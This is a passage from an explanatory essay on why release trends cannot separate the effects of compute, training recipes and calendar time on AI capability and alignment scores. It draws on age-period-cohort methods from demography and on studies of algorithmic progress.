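For wages and birth weight, the estimate for the 1947 cohort was negative and two to three times as large as any other cohort's. For mortality it was positive, meaning more deaths than the earlier trend implied, and about twice as large as any other cohort's. To judge whether chance could explain this, he randomly swapped neighbouring ages 10,000 times and recalculated the estimate each time. The p-value was 0.0013 for wages and 0.0002 for the other three outcomes, the smallest his formula can produce with 10,000 swaps.

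Reynolds's test lets a cohort's health and skills matter more in some years than others, but it assumes that whatever affects 33-year-olds in a given pair of years is as likely to affect 34-year-olds instead. A policy with an age limit could break this assumption, but to produce his result the limit would have to follow one cohort, moving from age 30 to 31 to 32 as the years passed. That seems unlikely, and the same birth year stands out in four outcomes. The mortality evidence is weaker, because the estimates for other cohorts often differ from zero too. The results show only that the trend across cohorts bent around 1947 and 1948, not that people born in 1948 were less healthy than those born in 1947.

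### What four releases determine

Reynolds could follow each cohort through many years, and a demographic table of that kind gives two independent slopes. A series of on-trend releases has only one model at each date, so it gives one slope. In the invented example, that slope is the fall of 0.6 points a year, and the sums bK + bS and bK + bQ remain unknown.

The forecast for the next release is also the same under both stories, so it can't show which is right. In year 4, S is 2.8, Q is 2.0 and K is 4.8. Under Story A, in which capability improves behaviour, the forecast is 10 − 0.5 × 4.8 = 7.6. Under Story B, in which only better recipes improve it, the forecast is 10 + 0.25 × 4.8 − 1.8 × 2.0 = 7.6. The company could test the new model, find the forecast score of 7.6 and still not know whether extra compute makes its models better or worse. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict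 the next on-trend model.

The second difference of the scores is zero in both stories, because scale and recipes advance steadily. In general, for releases at equal intervals, it equals

(bK + bS) × (second difference of S) + (bK + bQ) × (second difference of Q)

If only one input changes pace, we can therefore recover one of the sums. Suppose that after year 3 the company doubles its compute growth from 0.7 to 1.4 a year, while recipes change at the same pace as before. The score in year 4 is then 7.25 in story A and 7.775 in story B. The yearly change in score has shifted by −0.35 in story A and +0.175 in story B. Dividing these shifts by 0.7, the change in compute's pace, gives bK + bS, which is −0.5 in story A and +0.25 in story B. Because the year 4 model is off-trend, this is the previous section's comparison made over time within one series.

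A recipe can also change the score directly, without changing the pace of S or Q. The invented series below compare a safety technique that lowers the score once, by 1 point, with a change that makes every later release improve faster.

| Year | No change | One-off fall in year 2 | Faster fall from year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
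| 3 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Second differences, years 2 to 4 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, +1, 0 | −0.4, 0, 0 |

A one-off fall produces two nonzero second differences with opposite signs, while a lasting change of pace produces only one, called a kink. Telling them apart requires at least one further release after the change.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI finds that capability gains have sped up on two measures. The best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The testing organisation METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Growth in this time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

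Dates advance at a constant rate, so a change in the pace of capability growth makes capability and release date less correlated. Suppose an alignment score fell by 0.6 points a year before April 2024. If capability caused the fall, each point on the capability index lowered the score by 0.075, and the fall should have accelerated to about 1.1 points a year once capability growth sped up. If the cause was something that improves steadily over time, such as developers' experience with safety testing, the fall should have stayed at 0.6 points a year. After two years, the predictions differ by about 1 point.

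A change in the trend's slope only slightly weakens the link between capability and release date. If releases are spread evenly over four years and the index rises by exactly 8 points a year in the first two and 15 in the last two, the correlation between index and date is still 0.989, which gives a variance inflation factor of about 44. Nearly all the power to separate capability from date would still have to come from models that scatter around the trend.

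### Noise and the number of releases

Second differences magnify measurement error. The middle of the three scores counts twice in the formula, which multiplies its error variance by four. If the three scores have independent errors with the same variance, the variance of the second difference is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 times that of one score, and its standard error is about 2.4 times as large.

A test of about 8,000 conversations measures a score near 9 per cent with a standard error of about 0.3 points. The second difference of three such scores has a standard error of about 0.7 points, twice the 0.35-point shift in story A. For that shift to equal two standard errors, the company would need roughly 150,000 conversations for each model. This calculation covers only the error from sampling conversations. If each release also has quirks unrelated to scale or recipe efficiency, a longer test will measure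 them more precisely but not remove them.

Three consecutive record scores on Epoch AI's index show how unstable such calculations are. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scored 155.1, GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) scored 156.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) scored 158.6. The releases were 56 and 28 days apart, so the rate of progress seems to have quadrupled from about 7 to about 30 points a year. But the 90 per cent intervals for the three scores are each four to six points wide and overlap. A second difference that ignored the dates would also wrongly treat the two gaps as equal.

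Longer stretches reduce the noise, but there are few releases to use. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, from September 2024 to June 2026, and ten record-setting models of the older kind since March 2023. By contrast, Reynolds averaged each estimate over many years of data, with thousands of people or more in each year. The index is also least certain for the oldest models. The interval for GPT-3.5, released in March 2022, runs from 104 to 122, and Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

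### Capability has no natural unit

Second differences of age make sense because every year is the same length, but nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 140 on a capability index is as large as the one from 140 to 150. For example, three invented models released a year apart could be scored on three scales that all rank them in the same order.

| Model | Longest task, in hours | Doublings of task length | Benchmark score, per cent |
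|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 70 |
| Second difference | +1 | 0 | −10 |

Progress speeds up on the first scale, is steady on the second and slows down on the third. Adding a constant to a scale or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the sign of the second difference, but any other order-preserving rescaling can create or remove curvature.

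Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) converts METR's time horizons to logarithms before fitting trends, because this makes the trend roughly straight. The 40 per cent speed-up is therefore an increase in the rate of doubling. Measured in hours, progress would have accelerated even if the doubling time had never changed. Epoch AI's mathematics index is spaced on a different assumption, that each extra point multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by a fixed factor. Epoch AI describes a value on its main index as "an abstract number" when taken alone.

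A smooth rescaling of the capability scale cannot remove a sharp corner in a trend, because it stretches the scale by almost the same factor just before and just after the corner. But a few releases, months apart, are rarely enough to distinguish a corner from a gentle curve. Epoch AI compared eight curves, including straight lines, lines with a break and several kinds of accelerating growth, by how well each predicted later models. On any one measure, several accelerating curves did well. Bends at the same date among models of very different capability would be better evidence of a real change, since the effect of a rescaling depends on capability, not date.

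Effective compute partly avoids this problem. Matching a model to a reference recipe requires only a ranking, so K stays the same under any rescaling of the index that preserves the order of models. But nobody has trained a model with a 2020 recipe at the scale needed to match the best models of 2026. Analysts have to extrapolate, which again requires assuming a shape for the relationship between compute and capability.

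The shape of a trend in alignment scores also depends on the scale. A fall from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent slows down in percentage points but is steady in halvings. Demographers also have to choose a scale for their outcomes, and Reynolds used the logarithm of the death rate. With AI models, the scale for one of the causes is uncertain too.

### One bend, several possible causes

Even a well-measured kink in a release trend shows when something changed, but not what changed. Epoch AI found that a separate straight line for reasoning models best fit three of its four measures. That line started with a jump and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. But over the same few months, developers also began to use far more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and to use more compute on each answer, so release dates cannot separate the effects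 of these changes.

The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models taking this test have only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. That would fit the idea that the new training sped up progress mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. The evidence is weak, though, because WeirdML covers only about a year of models from before the change.

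A bend in an alignment score around 2024 could come from the new training used for reasoning models, the additional compute they use for each answer, their written reasoning, or a revision of the tests. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. If each company's score bent when its own models changed, a revision of the tests would be an unlikely explanation. It would remain unclear which of the other three causes was responsible, because each company adopted all three at once.

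## What happened when researchers tried to separate compute from calendar time?

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the improvement in AI models came from more compute and how much came from better training recipes. Most of this research concerns performance, particularly how well models predict text. None of it measures alignment, but the question has the same form there. The first large study used the calendar year as a proxy for the recipe. Later researchers trained models with both old and new recipes and reached a different answer.

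### The year as a stand-in for the recipe

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Anson Ho also led the later *Rosetta Stone* paper on benchmarks. The outcome in 2024 was loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that other researchers had fitted to controlled training runs in 2022:

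loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^d

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The exponents a and d set how quickly the loss falls as the model and its dataset grow. Their preferred version left out E because they could not estimate it well from their data.

They then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a model published a year later behaves as if it were somewhat larger and had somewhat more data, whoever trained it. Under this constraint, comparing models of different sizes from the same year shows the effect of scale, and comparing models of the same size from different years shows the effect of the recipe.

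Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The version they published at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90 per cent interval of about 2 to 22 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies that better recipes had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute (about 4.3 orders of magnitude), while actual compute grew about a million-fold (6 orders of magnitude).

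Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues called the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation and noted that no comparison in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000. They also warned that compute and methods had advanced together, which made their contributions hard to separate.

They could estimate total efficiency growth much more precisely than its split between parameters and data. When they allowed efficiency to grow separately for each, neither growth rate differed significantly from zero. When they refitted the equation to resampled data, a higher rate for one usually came with a lower rate for the other, but the sum of the two was positive in 95 per cent of the refits.

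They also tried versions in which better methods change the exponents, so the gain from a method depends on how much compute a developer uses. These explained between 88 and 91 per cent of the variation in models left out of the fit, against about 91 per cent for the preferred version. The data therefore gave little support to the assumption that a recipe helps equally at every scale, which the 22,000 figure depends on.

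### Laboratories choose how much to train

Comparing models from the same year can isolate the effect of compute only if the models' sizes vary for reasons unrelated to their training recipes. Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this condition does not hold, because a laboratory can learn how good its methods are from small experiments before deciding how much compute to use. Economists call such a choice endogenous because it depends on something that also affects the outcome, in this case the quality of the methods.

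Whitfill works through a simple case in which only the amount of data matters and there is no floor. Let x be the logarithm of a model's dataset size and q the logarithm of the efficiency with which its recipe uses data. Then

log(loss) = constant − d·(x + q)

Both grow with the date t, but individual laboratories depart from the trend:

x = g·t + u

q = r·t + e

Here g is the usual yearly growth of datasets, and r is the yearly progress of recipes, which the analyst wants to know. The term u is how far a laboratory's dataset is above or below the usual size for its date, and e is how much better or worse its recipe is than usual for that date. The analyst observes x and t, but not e.

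If laboratories with better recipes tend to use more data, or less, then e is related to u. Write e = λ·u + noise, where λ is the average difference in recipe that goes with one extra unit of data. Since u = x − g·t, the equation becomes

log(loss) = constant − d·(1 + λ)·x − d·(r − λ·g)·t + noise

A regression on data and date will therefore estimate the return to data as d·(1 + λ) instead of d. Its estimate of recipe progress, the date slope divided by the data slope, will be

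(r − λ·g) / (1 + λ)

instead of r. If λ is positive, the regression gives data some of the credit that belongs to better recipes, and progress looks too slow. If λ is negative (but above −1), progress looks too fast.

The total is still right, because multiplying the data slope by g, a year's usual growth in data, and adding the date slope gives d·(g + r) for any λ. But the total is divided incorrectly between data and date, just as it can be among age, period and cohort.

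The size of λ is the correlation between u and e, multiplied by the spread of e and divided by the spread of u. The spread of u is how much dataset sizes vary around their time trend, so the bias grows as laboratories follow a common trend more closely. Adding models can average out the noise that the variance inflation factor describes, but it does not reduce the bias if laboratories sized those models in the same way.

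The growth rates from the invented example show how large the error can be. Suppose many companies release models, compute (S) grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and recipe efficiency (Q) by 0.5, and a typical recipe is 1.3× more or less efficient than the norm for its date. An analyst regresses effective compute on S and the date. The correct estimates are a return to compute of 1 and recipe progress of 3.2× a year.

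| Typical departure of compute from its trend | Correlation between recipe and compute departures | Estimated return to compute | Estimated recipe progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.8 | +0.5 | 1.25 | 1.8× |
| Factor of 1.8 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 7.9× |
| Factor of 1.3 | +0.5 | 1.50 | 1.3× |
| Factor of 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 50× |

If the regression's outcome were an alignment score instead of effective compute, the estimated effect of compute could have the wrong sign. In story B, ten times the compute raises the rate of unwanted behaviour by 0.25 points, and a recipe ten times as efficient lowers it by 1.55 points. The figures in the first row of the table give a λ of 0.25, so the regression would estimate the effect of ten times the compute as 0.25 − 0.25 × 1.55, or about −0.14 points. Scaling up would appear to make models safer because the companies that scaled up most also had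 better recipes.

The correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality could be positive or negative. Whitfill suggests that firms with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because good data engineering helps with both. But a company whose algorithms are good enough to lead with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a large one. He simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. A correlation of +0.5 produced an average estimate of 16.5 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93 per cent. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed recipes vary, and that readers should not take them too seriously.

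As evidence that the bias is real, he compares two estimates of d. Experiments that train many models with a single recipe give about 0.37, and selection cannot affect this estimate because the recipe is constant. The 2024 study of published models gives about 0.04. Dividing the same date slope by 0.37 instead of 0.04 would cut the estimated rate of progress by a factor of about nine.

Selection probably does not explain the whole gap. The ninefold correction leaves the date slope unchanged, but in Whitfill's model selection distorts that slope too. The 2024 study's date slope for data was 0.036. If selection alone had reduced d from 0.37 to 0.04, and datasets had grown by more than about 12 per cent a year, the formula above would imply that recipes became less efficient over the decade, which is hard to believe. Whitfill says the two estimates could differ for many other reasons. One, which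 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already suggested, is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where curves with quite different exponents look alike.

### Old and new recipes trained side by side

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by assigning the recipe and the compute themselves. Gundlach and colleagues did this with their modern and older-style Transformers and with an LSTM, a type of network common in language research before the Transformer. They first changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The largest saving was a factor of 1.87, which came from moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range.

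The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same loss, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times less. Four changes made to the Transformer after 2017 gave a combined gain of 1.33 times, against a predicted 3.55. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the other parts do not suit the engine. Removing one component from a modern recipe likewise exaggerates what that component contributed.

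They also took estimates from other studies for three improvements that are hard to test on small models: better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. With these included, the total gain they could account for at small scale was about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold figure, which is 290 times larger.

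To explain the difference, they trained each type of network at a range of sizes. The loss above the floor was proportional to compute^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and compute^−0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, a factor of about 2.5 for every tenfold increase in its compute. The older-style Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the changes since 2017 seem to help about equally at every scale.

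The researchers extended these lines to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer recipe gave a factor of 352. A new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data gave a further factor of 3.7, which they calculated from published equations. Changes that help equally at every scale gave a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale.

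### Progress that arrives only with scale

This result undermines the idea that time has a separate effect. In the 2024 study's equation, efficiency rises with date at every level of compute, as if new ideas arrived at a steady rate. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the gain comes from two old ideas that became more valuable as compute grew. Compute for notable models has increased about fourfold a year, so a gain that depends on compute looks like steady progress when plotted against date. The date slope then largely reflects an interaction between compute and training recipe.

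*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the difference with figures from an earlier version of the same study. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 at the compute levels developers actually used. If compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, and nearly all of it would still have come from the Transformer.

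The measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share the same recipe, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

In the notation used for alignment scores, Q no longer depends only on the recipe. Suppose the efficiency of the invented company's latest recipe, relative to the reference recipe, grows by 0.4 factors of ten with each tenfold increase in compute. Training the year 3 recipe with ten times the compute then raises effective compute by 1.4 factors of ten instead of 1. In story B, extra capability without better safety training makes behaviour worse, so the score should rise from 8.2 to 8.55. An analyst who counted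 the extra 0.4 as recipe progress would assume safety training that the company never did, and would predict a fall to 7.83.

The case for scale-dependent gains depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling runs had about 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended the lines about five orders of magnitude beyond roughly 10^17 operations. To test how sensitive the result is, they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction. The total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the curves keep the loss they had at 10^16 operations, and from 17 to 2.16 million if the curves may also shift at that point. The 2024 figure of 22,000 lies inside both ranges, so the rough agreement between 3,360 and 22,000 is weak evidence for either number.

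The LSTM result also calls for caution because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But in their tests the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the measured progress however they varied the exponents, and this conclusion is safer than any of the totals. They may even have undercounted the scale-dependent changes, since they treated the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as constant. Forethought cites two studies in which that gain grew with compute, reaching 7-fold and 20-fold at large scales.

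### Later estimates

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues took another route in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Because they took the return to compute from families of LLaMA models that share a recipe, Whitfill's e is the same for every member of a family, and selection cannot bias the slope. The slopes averaged 0.168 capability points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, capability at constant compute rose by 0.297 points a year, which gives a yearly gain of

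exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The wide range around this figure, from no gain to 50-fold, comes mostly from differences between the LLaMA families. When the researchers tracked the models with the most efficient recipes instead of the most capable ones, they found a gain of about 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

Comparing models within a family solves the selection problem but doesn't account for a possible interaction between recipe and compute. The method applies the same slope to every recipe, and Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test whether better recipes change the return to compute. The LLaMA families have different slopes, which could be a sign of this effect or could be noise.

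In the most direct experiment so far, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained all 49 combinations at one level of compute. They judged the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. With 10^19 operations, the newest model recipe was worth 3.7 times more compute than the oldest, and the newest text collection was worth 12 times more.

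The 2024 study's equation does not separate better data from better use of data, so the progress the study attributed to algorithms may have come largely from choosing better text.

Patel and Han conclude that improvements in recipe and data are mostly independent, since adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores across the grid. The improvements seem to overlap more when measured by compute. Together, the newest recipe and newest data improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, while multiplying their separate gains gives a factor of 44. Most cells in the grid have only one training run, so an interaction is hard to distinguish from chance.

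Their yearly figure of 1.57 is about half the threefold gain that the 2024 study found. They give several reasons for the gap, including that some recipe improvements only help at larger scales. They also suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models, which can handle lower-quality text. In that case, the gains from better data would shrink with scale while the gains from the Transformer grew, and an experiment at one level of compute could not show either trend.

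The main lesson for the identification problem is that calendar time was only a stand-in for the training recipe. An experimenter who chooses the recipe has the kind of direct measure that Fienberg and Mason had in mind. The date-based equation estimated gains in the thousands, but at small scale they came to less than a hundred, and much of the rest seemed to depend on compute. Epoch AI now says that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

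Agreement between published estimates is not very reassuring either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and about 7½ months. The first two measure training efficiency, and the essay considers each misleading for a different reason. The third measures the cost of running a model, and the essay attributes most of that gain to distillation.

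All the experiments described here cover pretraining. Developers shape a model's behaviour largely in post-training, so release date in a regression of alignment scores would be a proxy for post-training methods, which none of these experiments varied. Experiments on post-training are harder to design. Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training, so its results depend on the choices made at every earlier stage, and it can reward a model's successes only if the model is already capable enough to succeed sometimes. Forethought notes that no one has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning change with compute, as others have for pretraining.

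## Do constraints set by convention or by the estimator carry over to AI models?

Researchers who have only the scores of published models cannot choose each model's recipe and compute, as experimenters can. To separate the effects in a release trend, they have to add a constraint, as demographers do. Demographers have mostly left out a variable, set the effects of two groups equal, used an estimator that favours small effect estimates, or treated some of the effects as random draws. In the last two methods, the estimation method includes the constraint, and many researchers do not realise that they have made an assumption.

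The invented company's four releases make a simple test case. Let u be the effect on the alignment score of ten times the compute with the same recipe (bK + bS), and let w be the effect of a recipe ten times as efficient with the same compute (bK + bQ). The releases show only that

0.7u + 0.5w = −0.6

In story A, u and w are both −0.5. In story B, u is +0.25 and w is −1.55, so extra compute makes the models behave worse. An analyst who reports a single value for u from these releases has added a constraint.

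### Leaving a variable out

Fosse and Winship describe dropping age, period or cohort as by far the most common approach, and say that many researchers do it without mentioning the identification problem. Someone who drops cohort assumes that its slope and its departures from a straight line are both zero. Researchers cannot test the first assumption with the data, but they can test the second because second differences are estimable. They have generally overlooked this test.

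The nine-cell table shows the limits of such a test. In the original version, where the outcome equals the period number, a researcher can drop any one of the three variables and still fit every cell, so the test rejects nothing. If the outcome in period 3 is 4 instead of 3, cohort 2 scores 1 point more than cohort 1 at age 0 but 2 points more at age 1. A model with only age and cohort effects requires these gaps to be equal, so the test rejects dropping period. It still cannot determine how much of the steady rise is due to period.

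The choice of what to leave out can reverse a finding. In an earlier study of mental health in Britain, Bell explicitly assumed that there was no period trend. This changed the estimated course of mental health over a lifetime from a U shape, with the low point in midlife, to a more or less continuous decline, which he argues is more plausible. His assumption was weaker than dropping period, because a zero trend still allows for temporary changes, such as a bad year during a recession.

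The AI counterpart is to regress an alignment score on release date and treat the slope as the effect of capability. For the invented company, the score falls by 0.6 points a year while capability grows by 1.2 factors of ten a year, so the analyst reports that each factor of ten lowers the score by 0.5 points. This is story A, which assumes that scale and recipe affect the score only through capability. A second analyst, who leaves out the recipe, attributes the whole decline to compute and gets u = −0.86. A third leaves out compute and gets u = 0 and w = −1.2.

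All three analysts fit the four scores perfectly. For a model with the year 3 recipe and ten times the compute, they forecast scores of 7.7, 7.3 and 8.2. If story B is true, the score will be 8.45, worse than any of them forecast.

This method works less well for AI releases than for demographic tables. A table with many ages and periods can at least show that a smaller regression model fits poorly. Four on-trend releases have no bends and no scatter, so every smaller regression model passes. An analyst with enough off-trend releases for a useful test can include both scale and recipe in the regression and has no reason to drop either.

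### Setting two groups equal

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers mostly preferred the equality constraint of Mason and colleagues, which gives two neighbouring groups the same effect and looks much less demanding. In Bell's even more modest-looking version, a researcher labels all 18-year-olds as 19, so age no longer exactly equals period minus cohort and the software returns three slopes.

Software can also impose such a constraint without the user requesting it. Luo and Hodges (2019), in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models*, note that some programs respond to linear dependence by arbitrarily dropping one column of the data. If the column represents an age group, dropping it sets that group's effect equal to the reference group's, the baseline for comparing all the others.

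Rodgers warned in 1982, in a passage that Fosse and Winship quote, that a constraint of this kind seems trivial but is "exquisitely precise". He wrote that its effects multiply, so a slight mismatch with reality or a small measurement error can change the estimates greatly. Suppose two neighbouring cohorts truly differ by a small amount d, and the constraint sets them equal. The data fix all the bends in the cohort trend, so the only way to remove d from that step is to tilt the whole trend. Every cohort step and every age step then loses d, and every period step gains it.

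In *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis*, Jiménez González, Mattei and colleagues (2026) examined births in Puerto Rico from 1948 to 2022, using 7 age groups, 15 periods and 21 cohorts. Among other constraints, they held the effects of the tenth and eleventh cohorts close to zero because complete fertility data were available for both. With these constraints, they concluded that cohort effects explain the fall in births better than period effects do, unlike in South Korea or the United States.

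If the two cohorts' birth rates in fact differed by 5 per cent because of cohort, setting their cohort effects equal would distort the trend across all 21 cohorts by a factor of 1.05^20, or about 2.7, and the trend across the 15 periods by a factor of about 2. By comparison, fertility fell by 82 per cent, a factor of about 5.6. Complete data are a good reason to trust the figures for these cohorts, but not to assume that the cohorts are alike. The study's other evidence does not depend on the constraint. In a 2024 survey, for example, 85 per cent of mothers aged 40 to 44 planned no more children, which suggests that women were not simply postponing births.

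Some equality constraints have better support. In their study of tuberculosis, Mason and Smith equated ages 5 to 9 with ages 10 to 14 on theoretical grounds. Bell singles this out as a justified case, as do Fosse and Winship. Fosse and Winship also point out that setting more than two groups equal imposes more constraints than necessary. The extra constraints can then conflict with the data.

With AI models, the equivalent is to say that two releases share a recipe, so that any difference in their scores must come from compute. If the invented company's analyst says this about the models of years 2 and 3, the whole fall of 0.6 goes to compute and u is −0.86 again. Even a claim that is nearly true can mislead. If the recipes differ slightly, the analyst's estimate is

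estimated u = u + w × (recipe gap ÷ compute gap)

with both gaps in factors of ten. Take story B, and suppose the second model has twice the compute of the first (a gap of 0.3) and a recipe that is 1.26 times as efficient (a gap of 0.1). The estimate is 0.25 − 1.55 × 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = −0.27, which has the wrong sign. If the second model has a hundred times the compute, the same slip in the recipe gives 0.17, which is close to the truth.

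Two consecutive models in a release series therefore make the worst pair, because the compute gap is small and the developer has had months to improve the recipe. The best pair is a small model and a large one that the same team trained at the same time.

A developer's documentation could justify the assumption if it states that two models had the same architecture, mixture of training text and post-training, and differed only in size and amount of training. The statement about post-training matters most for an alignment score. A shared name or version number is not enough, and neither is an equal Q, which need not reflect safety training. Meta's LLaMA generations come close, since each includes models of more than one size. A generation with three or more sizes also allows the check that Fosse and Winship suggest. If the recipe is the same and the effect of compute is steady, each step up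 in compute should give about the same u.

Of the four methods, this one carries over best, because two AI models can have the same recipe and a developer can say so. Training records can support the constraint, whereas demographers have to rely on theory.

### Choosing the smallest estimates

Since the 2000s, many researchers have used a mathematical rule to choose among the solutions. The best-known rule is the intrinsic estimator, which Wenjiang Fu, Yang Yang and Kenneth Land developed and defended in a series of papers. It takes the point on the line of solutions closest to the origin, which is the set of effects with the smallest sum of squares. Statisticians call this the minimum-norm solution.

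Researchers have repeatedly reached this solution by different methods. O'Brien (2015), in *Age–Period–Cohort Models and the Perpendicular Solution*, lists the minimum-norm, Moore–Penrose and principal components solutions as forms of it. Principal components regression replaces correlated variables with combinations of them and drops any combination that does not vary. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large effects, gives similar results.

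Yang, Fu, Land and their colleagues present the intrinsic estimator as a general-purpose tool that gives one set of estimates without requiring the researcher to decide which groups are alike. They argue that it is unbiased and has the smallest variance, that it did better than equality constraints on simulated data, and that its results for Americans' vocabulary resembled those of a hierarchical model, a quite different method. Its critics agree that researchers' own constraints are often arbitrary. A fixed rule has some appeal because nobody can adjust it to get a preferred result.

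Fosse and Winship (2018), in *Moore–Penrose Estimators of Age–Period–Cohort Effects*, accept the statistical properties but explain their limits. "Unbiased" means that the estimates from many samples would average out to the answer the same rule would give for the whole population, which need not be the true one. The estimates come close to the true effects only if the true slopes happen to satisfy the estimator's constraint, or if all three are near zero. Fosse and Winship know of no social, biological or cultural theory that gives a reason to expect this.

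The constraint also changes with the shape of the table. Applied to the nine-cell table, the intrinsic estimator gives slopes of 0.125 for age, 0.875 for period and 0.125 for cohort. If the researcher keeps collecting data and the outcome keeps rising by exactly 1 each period, the estimates become 0.35, 0.65 and 0.35 by the tenth period. The trend has not changed, but a longer table gives period effects more weight in the sum of squares, so a different solution has the smallest sum.

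A more damaging problem is that the intrinsic estimator's answer depends on how the researcher codes the categories. In any regression with categories, a researcher can measure each group against the first group, the last group or the average. This choice normally changes the printed numbers but not the conclusions. With the intrinsic estimator, it can change the conclusions too. Luo, Hodges and colleagues (2016) reanalysed three published studies in *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes*. The table below gives the estimator's results for vocabulary test scores from 1976 to 2000 in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults.

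| Groups measured against | Period trend | Cohort trend |
|---|---|---|
| The average | Modest fall until 1986–90, then a sharp rise | Little trend |
| The first group | Steady rise | Strong decline |
| The last group | Sharp fall, then flat | Steady rise |

The data and the fit are the same in every row. Luo and colleagues also prove that for any point on the line of solutions, some coding makes it the intrinsic estimate. Land and colleagues reply that the intrinsic estimator uses only the coding that measures effects against their average, and that the others are "pseudo" versions. This definition makes the answer unique, but it does not explain why that coding should give the true effects. Luo and colleagues add that even this coding requires the researcher to omit one category, and that the answer depends on which one.

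The method remains in routine use. *Joinpoint regression and age-period-cohort analyses of global and Chinese acute hepatitis C* describes its estimates as "not dependent on arbitrary classical constraints". *Trend analysis and projection of the gastric cancer disease burden in Taiwan* describes the method as producing "unique, stable estimates with minimal bias".

For AI models, the coding problem turns into a problem of units. The smallest u and w that satisfy 0.7u + 0.5w = −0.6 are

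u = −0.6 × 0.7 ÷ (0.7² + 0.5²) = −0.57

w = −0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.7² + 0.5²) = −0.41

Now suppose the analyst measures recipe efficiency in doublings, a unit many reports on AI progress use, and leaves compute in factors of ten. Recipes then advance by 1.66 doublings a year instead of 0.5 factors of ten, and the same rule gives u = −0.13. The table converts the results for several choices of unit back to factors of ten.

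| How the analyst measures the inputs | u, per tenfold compute | w, per tenfold recipe efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Both in factors of ten | −0.57 | −0.41 |
| Recipe efficiency in doublings | −0.13 | −1.02 |
| Compute in doublings | −0.82 | −0.05 |
| Each divided by its own spread | −0.43 | −0.60 |

Every row reproduces the fall of 0.6 points a year exactly. Measuring the recipe in doublings gives larger numbers, so a smaller coefficient can account for the same fall, and the rule attributes more of the fall to the recipe. Ordinary regression doesn't have this problem, because converting the units of one variable changes only that variable's coefficient, by the conversion factor.

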